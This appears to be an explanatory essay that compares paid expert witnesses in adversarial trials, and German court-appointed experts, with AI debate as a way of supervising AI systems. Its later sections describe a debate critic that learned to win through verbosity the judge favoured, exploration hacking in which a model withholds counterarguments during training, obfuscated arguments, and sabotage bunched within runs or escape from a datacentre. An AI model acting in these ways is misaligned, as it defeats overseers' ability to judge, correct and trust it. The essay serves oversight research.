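# Courtroom Battles Between Paid Experts as a Precedent for AI Debate

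## How opposing experts testify in court, and how AI debate works

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems in which two of them argue for opposing answers to a question and a weaker judge, human or model, decides which wins and which loses. The AI company OpenAI proposed it in May 2018. Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Irving wrote in OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) that even if the two systems understand a problem better than the person judging them, that person may be able to tell which has the better argument, "similar to expert witnesses arguing to convince a jury".

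The technical paper behind the announcement, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), is more guarded. The researchers first point out that the sides in a legal argument are fixed, whereas their debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. They think this means nobody is rewarded for fooling the judge. They still call legal argument a useful analogy, because experts in court explain technical details to judges and juries who know nothing about the field. They add that understanding better when legal argument reaches the truth, and when it doesn't, would help people design AI debates. The passage is three sentences long and does not examine the legal evidence.

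### One lawsuit, two paid experts

Courts in the United States, England and other common-law countries mostly follow adversarial procedure, in which the parties gather and present the evidence and a largely passive judge or jury decides. Lawyers use the term "fact-finder" for the judge or jury that decides what happened.

In a hypothetical case, a woman cleans metal parts with an industrial solvent for nine years, develops kidney disease and sues the manufacturer in a US federal court. She has to show that the solvent can cause this disease in people (general causation) and that it caused hers (specific causation). Neither the lawyers nor the jurors know enough to settle either point, so each side hires an expert. Her lawyer may talk to several specialists before retaining one. The lawyer can leave out a specialist whose opinion is unwelcome, and the manufacturer will usually not learn what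 that opinion was.

She ends up hiring an epidemiologist, and the manufacturer hires a toxicologist. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for US judges, toxicologists control dose and exposure in experiments, often to find out how a substance does harm, while epidemiologists study whether exposure in a population is associated with a change in how often a disease occurs. Both witnesses are party-retained experts, meaning that each was chosen and is paid by one side. They charge for their time, and their fee is not allowed to depend on who wins.

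Before trial, each side names its expert and hands over a report prepared and signed by that expert. Rule 26 of the U.S. Court of International Trade, which follows the general federal rule, requires the report to contain a complete statement of the expert's opinions and the reasons for them. The general rule also requires the expert to list the data considered, recent publications, earlier cases and the pay for this one. Under guidance from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, the woman's treating physician does not have to write such a report if nobody retained the doctor for the lawsuit, but her lawyer must still disclose the doctor as a witness.

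The judge can bar an expert from testifying before the jury. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the fact-finder, rests on sufficient facts or data, and applies reliable methods reliably.

Suppose both experts pass. The woman's lawyer questions the epidemiologist first, which is direct examination, and the epidemiologist tells the jury that a study of solvent workers found kidney disease at twice the usual rate. The lawyer generally can't ask leading questions, which suggest the answer to the witness. In Texas, for example, *Rule 611. Mode and Order of Examining Witnesses and Presenting Evidence* bars most leading questions on direct examination and generally allows them when the opposing lawyer questions the witness.

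That second round is cross-examination, the questioning of a witness by the opposing side. The manufacturer's lawyer asks how much solvent the workers in the study handled and how much the plaintiff handled. The lawyer also asks whether the solvent entered her body and whether the date of her first symptoms fits her exposure, two questions that appear in an earlier edition of the judges' guide, the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. When the toxicologist testifies for the manufacturer, the plaintiff's lawyer can ask about the points that the National Academies list for animal research: which species the laboratory tested, how closely it resembles humans, and whether the chemical affects the same organ in both.

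Rule 611 in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence* requires federal judges to keep this questioning "effective for determining the truth". The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts those rules, clearly thinks that cross-examination helps achieve this. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), which discusses a draft rule on machine-generated evidence, notes that jurors can weigh a human expert's testimony in light of cross-examination, while a machine's output may be harder to attack.

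The epidemiologist may then return to rebut the toxicologist's testimony. After the lawyers sum up, the jurors withdraw and return a verdict, usually without giving reasons, and both experts are paid whichever side wins.

A French or German court would handle the same case under inquisitorial procedure, in which the court itself directs the inquiry, questions the witnesses and usually picks the expert. The judge would write questions about the solvent and the kidneys for a court-appointed expert, who answers to the court rather than to either party. The woman and the manufacturer could comment on the report and dispute it, but the main scientific account would come from someone neither of them had selected. Real legal systems mix adversarial and inquisitorial procedure to some degree.

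### The same question in an AI debate

Research groups run AI debates under different rules. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) sets out some of the most explicit. The debaters argued over questions about science-fiction stories that they had read and the judge had not. Some sessions used human debaters, many from New York University's debate team, as stand-ins for future AI systems, and others used OpenAI's model GPT-4.

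Under their rules, the solvent dispute would go roughly like this. A random draw assigns one model the answer "the solvent caused her disease" and the other "it did not". Both models can read the medical records and the studies, but the judge can't. The judge begins by stating a probability for each answer, say 50% each. The models then write opening statements without seeing each other's. Each statement can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotes from the source. The software highlights genuine quotes, so the judge can tell which quotes are real even though a debater's other claims may be false.

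From then on they take turns. The first model cites the study of solvent workers. The second quotes a line showing that those workers handled ten times as much solvent as the plaintiff. The first responds with a subgroup whose exposure was similar to hers. Between rounds the judge can ask questions, then updates the probabilities and either calls for another round or stops.

Michael and colleagues score each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally puts on its answer. If the judge ends at 80% for the first debater's answer and 20% for the second's, the first scores about −0.32 and the second about −2.32. Whatever moves the judge towards one side raises that side's score and lowers the other's. The judge's own score is the same logarithm for the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge prolonged the debate. Calculating the judge's score requires an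 answer key, which is available for a reading test but not for the dispute over our plaintiff's kidneys.

Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate mainly as a way to train models, though it could also be used just to reach decisions. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward, and here the reward is the verdict. They proposed training debaters by self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. Since human time is expensive, they expected a second model, trained to predict human verdicts, to judge most of the debates. After training, the model can answer users' questions without a debate.

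In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) carried out a version of this at Google DeepMind. One model plays both roles, solving a mathematics problem as the generator and attacking the solution as the critic. A weaker model, which stays fixed during training, then votes eight times on whether the generator's final answer is right. The generator's reward, *r*, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − *r*, so six favourable votes give the generator 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Both rewards are used to train the same model.

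No one assigns the generator an answer to defend, but AI debates differ considerably on this point. Michael and colleagues assigned the answers so that one debater always defended the correct one, which let them measure how often judges found it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an intermediate form where one debater picks its position and the other must oppose it. It also distinguishes all of these from another technique called "debate", in which several models discuss a problem and take a majority vote, with no judge to persuade. Courtroom experts are neither simply assigned a position nor selected without regard to their views. No one orders the epidemiologist to blame the solvent, but the side making that claim would probably not have called an epidemiologist who doubted it.

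To measure what the opponent adds, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues unopposed for one answer before the judge. The closest equivalent in court would be a trial at which only the manufacturer could afford an expert. In experiments by Michael and colleagues, the consultant had a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer and got twice the space per turn, so that the judge read about as much as in a debate. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots in which people rate a model's outputs. If the raters can't tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. Consultancy is still the baseline in recent work such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

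An inquisitorial version is harder to build. Michael and colleagues observe that an AI system could play the neutral magistrate only if someone had already trained it to seek the truth, which is the problem debate is supposed to solve.

### Which part corresponds to which

| Part | Civil trial with party-retained experts | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Party | The injured woman and the manufacturer, each with money at stake | Often nobody; the experimenter assigns the answers or a debater picks one |
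| Lawyer | Selects the expert, asks the questions, argues to the jury | The debater |
| Expert | Studies the evidence, signs a report, testifies | The same debater |
| Cross-examination | The opposing lawyer questions the expert | The opponent's replies, and in some designs direct questions |
| Fact-finder | A judge or jury, usually without training in the field | A person or a weaker model |
| Verdict | Decides who is liable and for how much | Names a winner or gives a probability; in training it sets the reward |
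| Payment | A fee for time, whoever wins | A reward that rises with the judge's belief in the debater's answer |

In court, a lawyer openly tries to win, while an expert is supposed to give an opinion they actually hold and must answer hostile questions about it. An AI debater does both jobs. It finds the evidence, decides what to leave out, and vouches for the rest. In the basic design, nobody questions it directly. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent from earlier in the debate. That copy can't adjust its answers to anything that has happened since.

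An AI debater often has no client. Its side is assigned at random, and the same model would have argued the opposite if assigned the other side. Some of the pressures on a hired expert, such as wanting to please a lawyer who may hire them again, therefore have no obvious source in AI debate. But the debater's reward depends almost entirely on the judge's verdict, an arrangement that courts forbid for experts' fees.

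### A judge who knows less than the speakers

The juror can't check the epidemiologist's study, and the person or model judging an AI debate has the same difficulty with the debaters' work. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods by which people or weaker models supervise AI systems more knowledgeable or capable than themselves.

Irving and colleagues ran a small-scale test of debate between two programs that saw an image of a handwritten digit. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels, three chosen by each program. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. After a debate, the program arguing for the true digit won 88.9% of the time if both programs had to declare their digit at the start. Its share fell to 74.4% when the other program could wait to see which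 false digit worked best. Much like that opening declaration, an expert's signed report commits the witness to a position before trial.

The experiment is very different from a toxicology dispute, since a pixel can't be false and the judge has no prejudices. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was having more information. Expert witnesses know more than a jury, but a very capable AI system may also reason better than the person judging it, and it's not obvious that what helps a judge who knows less will help one who reasons less well.

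In court and in AI debate, the hope is that an opponent can win easily by refuting a false claim. Irving and colleagues claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question, and support the claim with a formal result for idealised judges. But exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out. A debater can also benefit from the judge's weaknesses without exposing any flaw. In preliminary runs where Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques, the critic's texts grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured wordy answers.

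The debater in those runs was rewarded only for beating its opponent, and it learned to do so. When the judge knows less than either side, does the incentive to win favor the truth or only persuasiveness?

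## The case that a contest between opponents exposes falsehood

Lawyers who defend adversarial procedure generally believe that an advocate's desire to win helps bring out the truth, as long as the other side has an equally determined advocate.

Some supporters of the adversarial system also defend it for reasons that have little to do with truth. Freedman (1998) argues that the US Constitution protects the system's main parts, including the jury, the right to hire a lawyer and a passive judge, and complains that reformers tend to ignore this. Those rights belong to people who sue or face charges, and an AI debater has no comparable claim to a hearing, so only the arguments about finding facts apply to AI debate.

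### Each side looks for what the other leaves out

The American legal scholar Stephen Landsman wrote in 1983 that a "sharp clash of proofs" is most likely to produce the information a neutral decision-maker needs. Boudreau and McCubbins quote the line in *Nothing But the Truth* (2008). Landsman's earlier essay, *Decline of the Adversary System* (1980), lists what such a clash requires: a neutral and passive fact-finder, parties who develop the evidence, professional advocates, and rules for everyone's conduct. But in it he also suggests letting litigants choose the procedure that suits them.

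Walpin (2003), a New York litigator with more than 45 years' experience, argues in *America's Adversarial and Jury Systems* that the clash should work because a lawyer has a duty to find everything that helps the client. He says an investigating judge, however fair and hard-working, owes no litigant that much effort, and has other cases waiting and a limited budget from the state. Lawyers run short of time and money too, but they know their client's case and decide for themselves which leads to follow.

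Suppose the solvent manufacturer found kidney damage in a rat study years ago and never published the results. A court-appointed expert who reads the published literature won't find the study. The woman's lawyer has a strong reason to demand the company's files. The manufacturer's lawyer will search her medical records for another cause, such as years of heavy painkiller use, which her own lawyer would rather not bring up.

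A contest between opponents exposes what one side hides only if the other side wants it, can get at it and can afford to look for it. Walpin concedes that wealthy litigants have better odds. He answers that expensive lawyers also take unpaid cases and that a high fee doesn't guarantee good work. He adds that litigants under inquisitorial procedure depend on which judge they happen to get and can't replace a bad one. He draws mostly on his own experience and doesn't count how often advocates find evidence that a judge would have missed. Economists have modeled when opposed interests bring out the facts.

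Proponents of AI debate make almost the same argument about search. Irving and colleagues at OpenAI hope that training will lead to a Nash equilibrium, where neither debater can gain by changing only its own strategy, and that both will then search for details and counterarguments the other missed. The two sides are also better matched than most litigants, since the same model usually plays both. But there may be much less to search for. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, both debaters could read the same story, so neither had private information for the other to uncover.

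### Two advocates keep the question open

In a 1958 report on lawyers' professional responsibility, written with John Randall, the Harvard legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that someone who investigates alone tends to settle on an answer too early. The evidence soon starts to look familiar and the investigator labels the case. After that, the facts that fit the label stand out and the rest seem unimportant. Fuller thought that people naturally "judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar", and that two advocates prevent this by keeping both readings of the case open until someone has explored them.

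Law and Border's teaching slides, *Characteristics & Rationale of the Adversary System* (2009), point out that investigators need early theories just to decide what to investigate. The slides attribute premature conclusions to "ego investment" in those theories. Markus, an Ohio appeals judge, argues in *A Theory of Trial Advocacy* that a tribunal that comes to prefer one answer becomes an advocate itself, selects data to suit that answer, and can no longer test it fairly. English courts try to keep judges out of that position. Thomas (2023) explained in a lecture at Gresham College that the parties decide which witnesses to call, and that the judge may ask questions but shouldn't take over the advocate's role.

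In the solvent case, a court-appointed expert might notice that the workers in the main study handled ten times as much solvent as the plaintiff, decide that her exposure was too low, and never look for the subgroup whose exposure matched hers. Her own expert would look for it. Similarly, Walpin says he has often seen judges doubt a case after hearing an overview, then change their minds once a good lawyer brings out more facts.

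Fuller's argument assumes that a lone investigator's early theory distorts the search, and that two advocates committed from the start distort the overall picture less than that investigator would. The second assumption is far from obvious, and psychologists began testing it experimentally in the 1970s.

Fuller also thought some questions don't suit this kind of contest. In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), he describes a woman who left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". If one museum gets the Renoir, it may care less about the Cézanne and more about the Bellows. Each choice changes the value of the remaining paintings, so there is no single issue for the two sides to argue. He called such problems polycentric and compared them to a spider web, where a pull on one strand shifts the tension in all the others. He thought almost every lawsuit is polycentric to some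 degree, and that judges have to recognise when a case is too polycentric to be decided this way.

The debate proposal contains a version of Fuller's point about early answers. Irving and colleagues imagine two debaters, Alice and Bob, advising someone on a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The judge may already feel sure. Then Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. However certain the judge feels, the debate should continue until one debater thinks nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. In their experiment, Michael and colleagues instead let the judge decide when to stop and penalize each extra round, which gives a judge with a strong first impression a small reason to act on it.

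### An opponent can question the witness

John Henry Wigmore, the leading American scholar of evidence law in the early twentieth century, called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". He reasoned that witnesses questioned by their own side reveal only part of what matters. They may leave out circumstances that qualify their story or facts that make them less trustworthy, and the opposing lawyer has the strongest motive to bring these out.

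Walpin adds that a German judge summarizes a witness's testimony instead of keeping a verbatim transcript. Cross-examiners need the exact words, because a later witness may contradict a phrase that the judge left out as unimportant.

The US Supreme Court relied on cross-examination in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), its leading decision on scientific experts. The plaintiffs blamed their birth defects on Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. According to Gross, in *Substance and Form in Scientific Evidence*, they offered eight experts, who relied on a variety of studies. The lower courts had focused almost entirely on whether scientists generally accepted the experts' methods. The Supreme Court replaced that test with a more flexible one, under which trial judges should consider whether the theory can be tested and has been, whether it has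 been peer reviewed, how often the technique gives wrong results, and how widely scientists accept it.

Merrell Dow warned that without the old test, trials would become a "free-for-all" in which pseudoscience confused juries. The Court found this too pessimistic about jurors and the adversarial system. It named vigorous cross-examination, contrary evidence, and careful instruction on the burden of proof as the traditional ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence." It cited one of its own earlier decisions there, but no research on jurors.

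The Court was fairly cautious in this passage, though people often quote it as a declaration of faith in cross-examination. It relied on the contest only for evidence that had passed the judge's screening, and judges could still take a case away from the jury if the evidence was too weak to support a reasonable verdict. Cross-examination works only if the lawyer knows where an expert's opinion is weak and the jurors notice when an attack on it succeeds. Psychologists have tested whether mock jurors can notice this.

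An AI debater should be better than a lawyer at finding the weak point in an opponent's argument, because it already knows roughly as much as its opponent, while a lawyer has to learn some toxicology for the trial. The judge still has to recognise a successful attack, though, and the basic debate design has no equivalent of the screening that the Supreme Court required. The software used by Michael and colleagues verified quotations but did not check the arguments that debaters built on them.

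### A neutral expert may be wrong

A court can avoid the clash of experts by appointing its own. Walpin objects that recognised experts can sincerely disagree about the same facts, and that a judge who picks just one will probably pick someone who holds the majority view. He says such a judge could have kept out testimony before Columbus that the world was round, or testimony before John Harrison that ships could find their longitude. The first example is historically wrong, since educated Europeans already knew the earth was round. The second is better, because Harrison was a clockmaker whose sea clocks solved a problem that many astronomers expected to solve by observing the moon.

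A court-appointed expert can make mistakes that don't come from following the majority view in the field, such as misreading a table or using an old exposure estimate. Under a purely inquisitorial system, the parties can comment on the expert's report, but nobody's main job is to find such mistakes. With opposing experts, each side pays someone to look for them.

A second expert is worth hearing only if they add more truth than error. A contest lets in Harrison, but also anyone willing to defend a bad theory for a fee. In *Daubert*, some supporters of the plaintiffs feared that screening by judges would impose a scientific orthodoxy. The Court acknowledged that judges would occasionally keep a real discovery from a jury, but found this acceptable because courts, unlike scientists, have to settle disputes finally and quickly.

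The argument has more force in AI debate than in court. A judge can appoint an epidemiologist with a long public record, while people supervising a very capable AI system may have no expert whom they already trust. If they heard only one system, they would be relying on the thing they're trying to check. But two copies of one model may share blind spots that experts with different training might catch in each other. If neither copy has thought of the correct minority view, a debate between them won't produce it.

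### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

Irving and colleagues base AI debate on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The argument for cross-examination is similar but less precise.

"AI Safety via Debate" uses a game to illustrate how a contest can expose a lie. Two players see a photograph of a cat, but the judge can't see it. Alice says it's a cat, and Bob has to say it's a dog. Alice marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that, so he says it's a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie Bob adds has to fit more of the picture, until the two disagree about a single pixel and Alice reveals it to the judge. The researchers played this informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, as long as the players knew what they were doing. They left formal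 experiments for later.

The mathematical version works similarly. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers up to 1,000, when there are really 168. The judge can add and can check whether a single number is prime, but can't count all the primes. Alice has to say how many lie in each half of the range. The true figures are 95 and 73, so to reach 170 she must misstate at least one. Bob points to a half with a false count, and Alice has to divide that half again. After about ten rounds, her false claim is about a single number, which the judge can check. For a range up to a trillion, about 40 rounds would be enough.

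Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. Let *H* be a judge who works quickly and answers yes or no to a question *q*. If one system gives an answer *x* with no opponent, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) is yes", a class called NP. Adding an opponent changes the form to ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*), which means that some statement *x* convinces the judge whatever reply *y* the opponent makes. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds may grow as a polynomial in the length of the question, perfect debaters can lead the judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The researchers call this an analogy and don't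 expect real systems to reach PSPACE.

The analogy could fail in three ways. Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is false, and he won't know if her argument is obfuscated, meaning that it is false but so long or tangled that even an honest opponent can't find the faulty step. The judge also has to get the last step right. And the debate has to end in something that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate a coin toss if the coin stays hidden. The plaintiff's dose of solvent nine years ago may be hidden in the same way, if her employer never measured it.

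Irving and colleagues also want a debater to lose if the opponent exposes one flaw, even when its other arguments stand. That keeps debates short, because the judge follows one disputed line and can ignore the rest. Nobody claims this for trials, where a jury may find for the woman even if one of her expert's studies is discredited. The jury may be right to do so, because an expert on causation often combines several weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues recognize this difficulty and suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated it. They say this would need experiments, since people often judge probabilistic arguments badly.

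### A safety case built on debate

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one covers an AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, doing work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

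The agent trains through debate both before and during its work. A separate "checker" model then debates the finished paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. To show that this is safe, the company would have to defend four claims.

| Claim | What could make it false | Closest argument in the courts |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play | A model avoids strategies that training would reinforce | Advocates search hard because they want to win |
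| When both play that well, wrong answers are rare | Obfuscated arguments, or judges who make systematic errors | The opponent exposes the flaw and the fact-finder sees it |
| The error rate stays low once the agent is in use | New kinds of question, or retraining that comes too late | None: each trial is a fresh contest |
| So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm | Errors that add up to sabotage, or an agent that escapes from the datacentre | None: courts accept that some verdicts will be wrong |

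Lawyers mostly take the first claim for granted. Walpin doesn't worry that an advocate will secretly hold back a winning argument, because the client, the fee and professional duty all give the advocate reason to use it. UK AISI, however, worries that a model might avoid a good counterargument during training to keep people from learning of it, a failure that researchers call exploration hacking. The institute lists several ideas for detecting this but says it doesn't yet know how to rule it out.

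For the second claim, UK AISI imagines a process that would take far too much work to run, in which debaters produce every possible argument and counterargument and human judges assess them all. Debate is supposed to reach nearly the same answers by following a single line of argument. The institute had in mind prover-estimator debate, a new design in which one model breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. It is meant to stop obfuscated arguments from winning, but it works only if small changes in those probabilities don't change the final answer. UK AISI left the space for evidence on that condition blank.

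The institute also doubts whether step-by-step argument suits every question. Some truths may come from experience with many examples and be impossible to argue for in steps. A debater might also use one word in two senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part wouldn't notice. Debate may also have difficulty with problems like that of Fuller's paintings. For example, one of the sample tasks is to find a suitable rule for storing context in a software tool, and a good rule may depend on many other design choices that the debaters aren't discussing.

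The fourth claim depends on how bad actions are distributed across runs. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of them are bad, and sabotaging a paper takes ten bad actions. The average run then contains two. If bad actions occur independently, about one run in 20,000 will contain ten or more. But if the agent concentrates them in particular runs, it can take ten in every fifth run and keep the same average. UK AISI assumes that each bad action could be as harmful as a skilled saboteur could make it, and resets the datacentre so that separate runs can't easily coordinate. Even so, a low average rate of bad actions wouldn't be enough unless something also stopped them from bunching within a run.

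UK AISI says that the whole argument "isn't that strong with current techniques", and it expects reliable human judgments to be among the hardest parts to get. It would limit the agent to technical questions on which people have fewer systematic biases. The quality of the human judgments affects nearly everything else, because the company would use debate to train the agent, retrain it and check its papers. Under *Daubert*, a judge screens expert evidence before cross-examination and can overrule a weak case afterwards. Repeating a debate ten times can catch a judge's random mistakes, but not a falsehood that the judge believes every time.

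## The case that a contest rewards persuasion and a neutral inquiry does better

Learned Hand, later one of the most admired judges in the United States, was a young lawyer when he published *Historical and Practical Considerations Regarding Expert Testimony* in 1901. He pointed out that courts once picked jurors who already knew the subject, or asked skilled people for advice that the courts were free to ignore. Letting each side call its own experts came later, and Hand thought the practice had survived for historical reasons that didn't justify keeping it.

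### A jury asked to decide what it cannot judge

Jurors can compare an ordinary witness's story with their own experience. An expert supplies general truths that jurors lack, such as how kidneys react to a solvent. When two experts contradict each other about such a truth, the jurors have to decide which expert is right, even though the court heard experts because the jurors couldn't answer the question themselves. They are choosing between statements based on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own", in Hand's words, which *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* quotes.

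Saks (2023) argues that a jury that doesn't know the field can't tell which expert's account is more accurate or complete. He calls the common reply that jurors can at least tell which expert is more credible "more of an illusion than a solution". He adds that the trial judge, who is supposed to screen out unsound testimony, has the same problem. In 2005 one US judge rejected the conclusions of both experts in a case because the two sides had "canceled each other out", and complained that he had no funds to appoint his own expert.

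Hand wanted a board of experts, or a single expert, called by neither side, to advise the jury on the general truths in dispute. Even Wigmore, who greatly admired cross-examination, wanted to get rid of partisan experts, as Weiss (2015) recounts in *John H. Wigmore on the Abolition of Partisan Experts*. Weiss quotes an early twentieth-century commentator's complaint that lawyers who would never pass a counterfeit bill would happily "palm off counterfeit expert testimony on a jury".

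Hand's objection applies to disagreements that take expertise to judge, such as whether a doubled rate of disease among other workers shows that the solvent causes it. It doesn't apply if the epidemiologist and the toxicologist disagree about how many hours a week the plaintiff cleaned parts, because the jurors can look at her timesheets. A neutral adviser doesn't make the jurors any better at judging the causal question. They no longer have to choose between two answers, but they have to trust whoever chose the adviser.

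### Advocates who want to win

Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, contrasted two theories of trials in *Courts on Trial* (1949). Under the "fight" theory, a court is most likely to discover the facts if each side fights as hard as it can. Under the "truth" theory, the court should try to obtain all the important evidence and consider it calmly. Frank thought US trials relied far too much on fighting, and he compared lawyers' tactics to throwing pepper in a surgeon's eyes during an operation. Lawyers coach their witnesses, confuse honest but timid ones on the other side, and keep quiet about evidence that would help their opponent.

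Frank also wrote that the partisan nature of trials "tends to make partisans of the witnesses" (quoted in Timmerbeil, 2003, *The Role of Expert Witnesses in German and U.S. Civil Litigation*). But he didn't want to abolish the contest, which he agreed could bring out considerations that a neutral investigator might miss. He wanted to restrain its tactics and have the government help find evidence, so that a litigant's money would matter less.

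Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in New York, similarly argued in *The Search for Truth* (1975) that the legal profession ranks truth too low among its aims. Advocates are hired to win, so they use their skills and the procedural rules to bring out the truth when it helps their client and to keep it out when it would hurt. Frankel didn't think a more active judge could easily fix this, because an American judge arrives knowing much less about the case than either lawyer and may do damage by interfering. He instead proposed requiring lawyers to disclose important facts even when these hurt their clients, with exceptions for privileged information. The obvious drawback is that clients would tell their lawyers less.

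In the solvent case, the plaintiff's lawyer wants to find the unpublished rat study, but the manufacturer's lawyer has an equally strong motive to resist demands for documents, or to hand over so many that nobody notices the study. Whether the contest uncovers more than it hides depends on whether evidence is easier to find or to hide, and neither Frank nor Frankel measured that.

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *Trials on Trial* (1980) that when one side is right and the other wrong, everything the wrong side spends makes an error more likely. Suppose the woman is right about the solvent, she and the manufacturer each spend $400,000, and the court spends $100,000. By Tullock's reasoning, $500,000 of the $900,000 makes the correct verdict more likely and $400,000 makes it less likely. If the court instead spent $800,000 on its own investigation and each party spent $50,000, only $50,000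 would make the correct verdict less likely. He also thought that parties get drawn into an arms race. If both sides double their spending, neither may gain much, but the trial costs nearly twice as much.

Tullock's calculation is too simple in at least two ways. A manufacturer with a losing case may still spend money finding true and relevant facts, such as a more accurate estimate of the plaintiff's exposure, and its attacks may force the plaintiff's expert to prepare better. The calculation also assumes that the court spends its money well. Lambert and Oytana (2019), in *Optimal Resort to Court-Appointed Experts*, model a judge who wants to decide correctly but finds work costly, and an expert who cares about both the truth and a good reputation. In their model, the judge generally works less than would be best for society, partly because the expert can do the work instead. The judge may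 also appoint experts too often. They suggest that courts match the use of experts to the complexity of the case.

These critics also predicted what would happen when people heard two experts with opposed interests. Experiments by Boudreau and McCubbins contradicted that prediction, though their subjects were solving mathematics problems rather than deciding lawsuits.

### How a German court uses its expert

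In *The German Advantage in Civil Procedure* (1985), the American legal historian John Langbein offered German procedure as a working alternative. He wanted judges to take the lead in gathering facts, while lawyers would still argue for their clients, as they do in Germany. He dismissed Wigmore's praise for cross-examination as "nothing more than an article of faith" (quoted in Bryan, *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure*, 2003).

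Langbein was especially critical of how Americans use experts. He reported that trial lawyers called them "saxophones", because the lawyer plays the tune. When he testified as an expert himself, he felt pressure to help his side by hiding doubts and playing down weak points. "Nobody likes to disappoint a patron", he wrote, and the expert also has a financial reason not to. He thought courts that keep hearing hired experts contradict one another come to distrust expertise in general.

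The solvent case would go differently in Germany. If the parties' written submissions disagree about whether the solvent caused the disease, the judge can order an expert opinion even if neither party asks for one. The judge can look for an expert on lists kept by chambers of commerce and other organisations. Bohlander, a former judge in Germany, writes in *The German Advantage Revisited* (1998) that courts usually also ask the parties to suggest names or agree on someone, but that very often the parties can't agree. The court usually appoints only one expert, partly to save money.

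The court writes the questions for the expert and may say which version of disputed facts to assume, for example that the woman used the solvent for 20 hours a week. Neither lawyer rehearses the testimony. After reading the report, the parties can ask the court to have the expert answer questions in person. Bohlander wrote that courts summoned experts to a hearing only in exceptional cases. But in *Litigation 2025*, a guide for practitioners, Pfitzner, von Schlabrendorff and Hecht (2025) describe a process that includes questioning in court after the written opinion.

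A party that dislikes the choice of expert can appeal it, or ask the court to remove the expert for incompetence, delay or bias. It can also ask for a second expert. The judge doesn't have to agree, but an unreasonable refusal can be grounds for appeal. The party can also hire an expert privately and submit the report, but German law treats it as part of the party's argument, not as independent expert evidence.

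The parties pay the expert through the court. The plaintiff would normally have to pay in advance, because she has to prove causation, but she could recover the cost if she won. Buse's *Expert Opinions in Commercial Proceedings in Germany*, a law firm's guide, says that a statute generally sets the rates. An expert who turns out not to have been neutral can lose the payment and perhaps face contempt proceedings. Many experts also earn much of their living from court work, which gives them a good reason to satisfy judges. Langbein relied heavily on this incentive. German experts who want more work have to please judges, who don't care which party wins, whereas American experts have to please lawyers.

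### Did Langbein idealise German practice?

Samuel Gross answered Langbein in *The American Advantage* (1987). He accepted that German litigation was faster and cheaper, and thought it more consistent. But he pointed out that nobody had comparable figures on how often courts in the two countries got the facts wrong, and such figures may be impossible to collect. Langbein could therefore show that German procedure avoided certain pressures on experts, but not that German verdicts were more accurate. Gross also defended some of the inefficiency of American courts because it discourages people from suing, a benefit unrelated to fact-finding.

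Ronald Allen and three co-authors published a harsher reply in 1988. They accused Langbein of incomplete research and generalising from too little data. They argued that a judge who runs the inquiry forms an opinion too early. They also cited a study of how German judges dictate summaries of testimony, which suggested that a judge can distort what witnesses say or steer them towards an expected answer. They feared that experts become "secret judges" whose conclusions the court adopts with a few stock phrases, and claimed that judges avoid appointing experts because doing so weakens their own authority.

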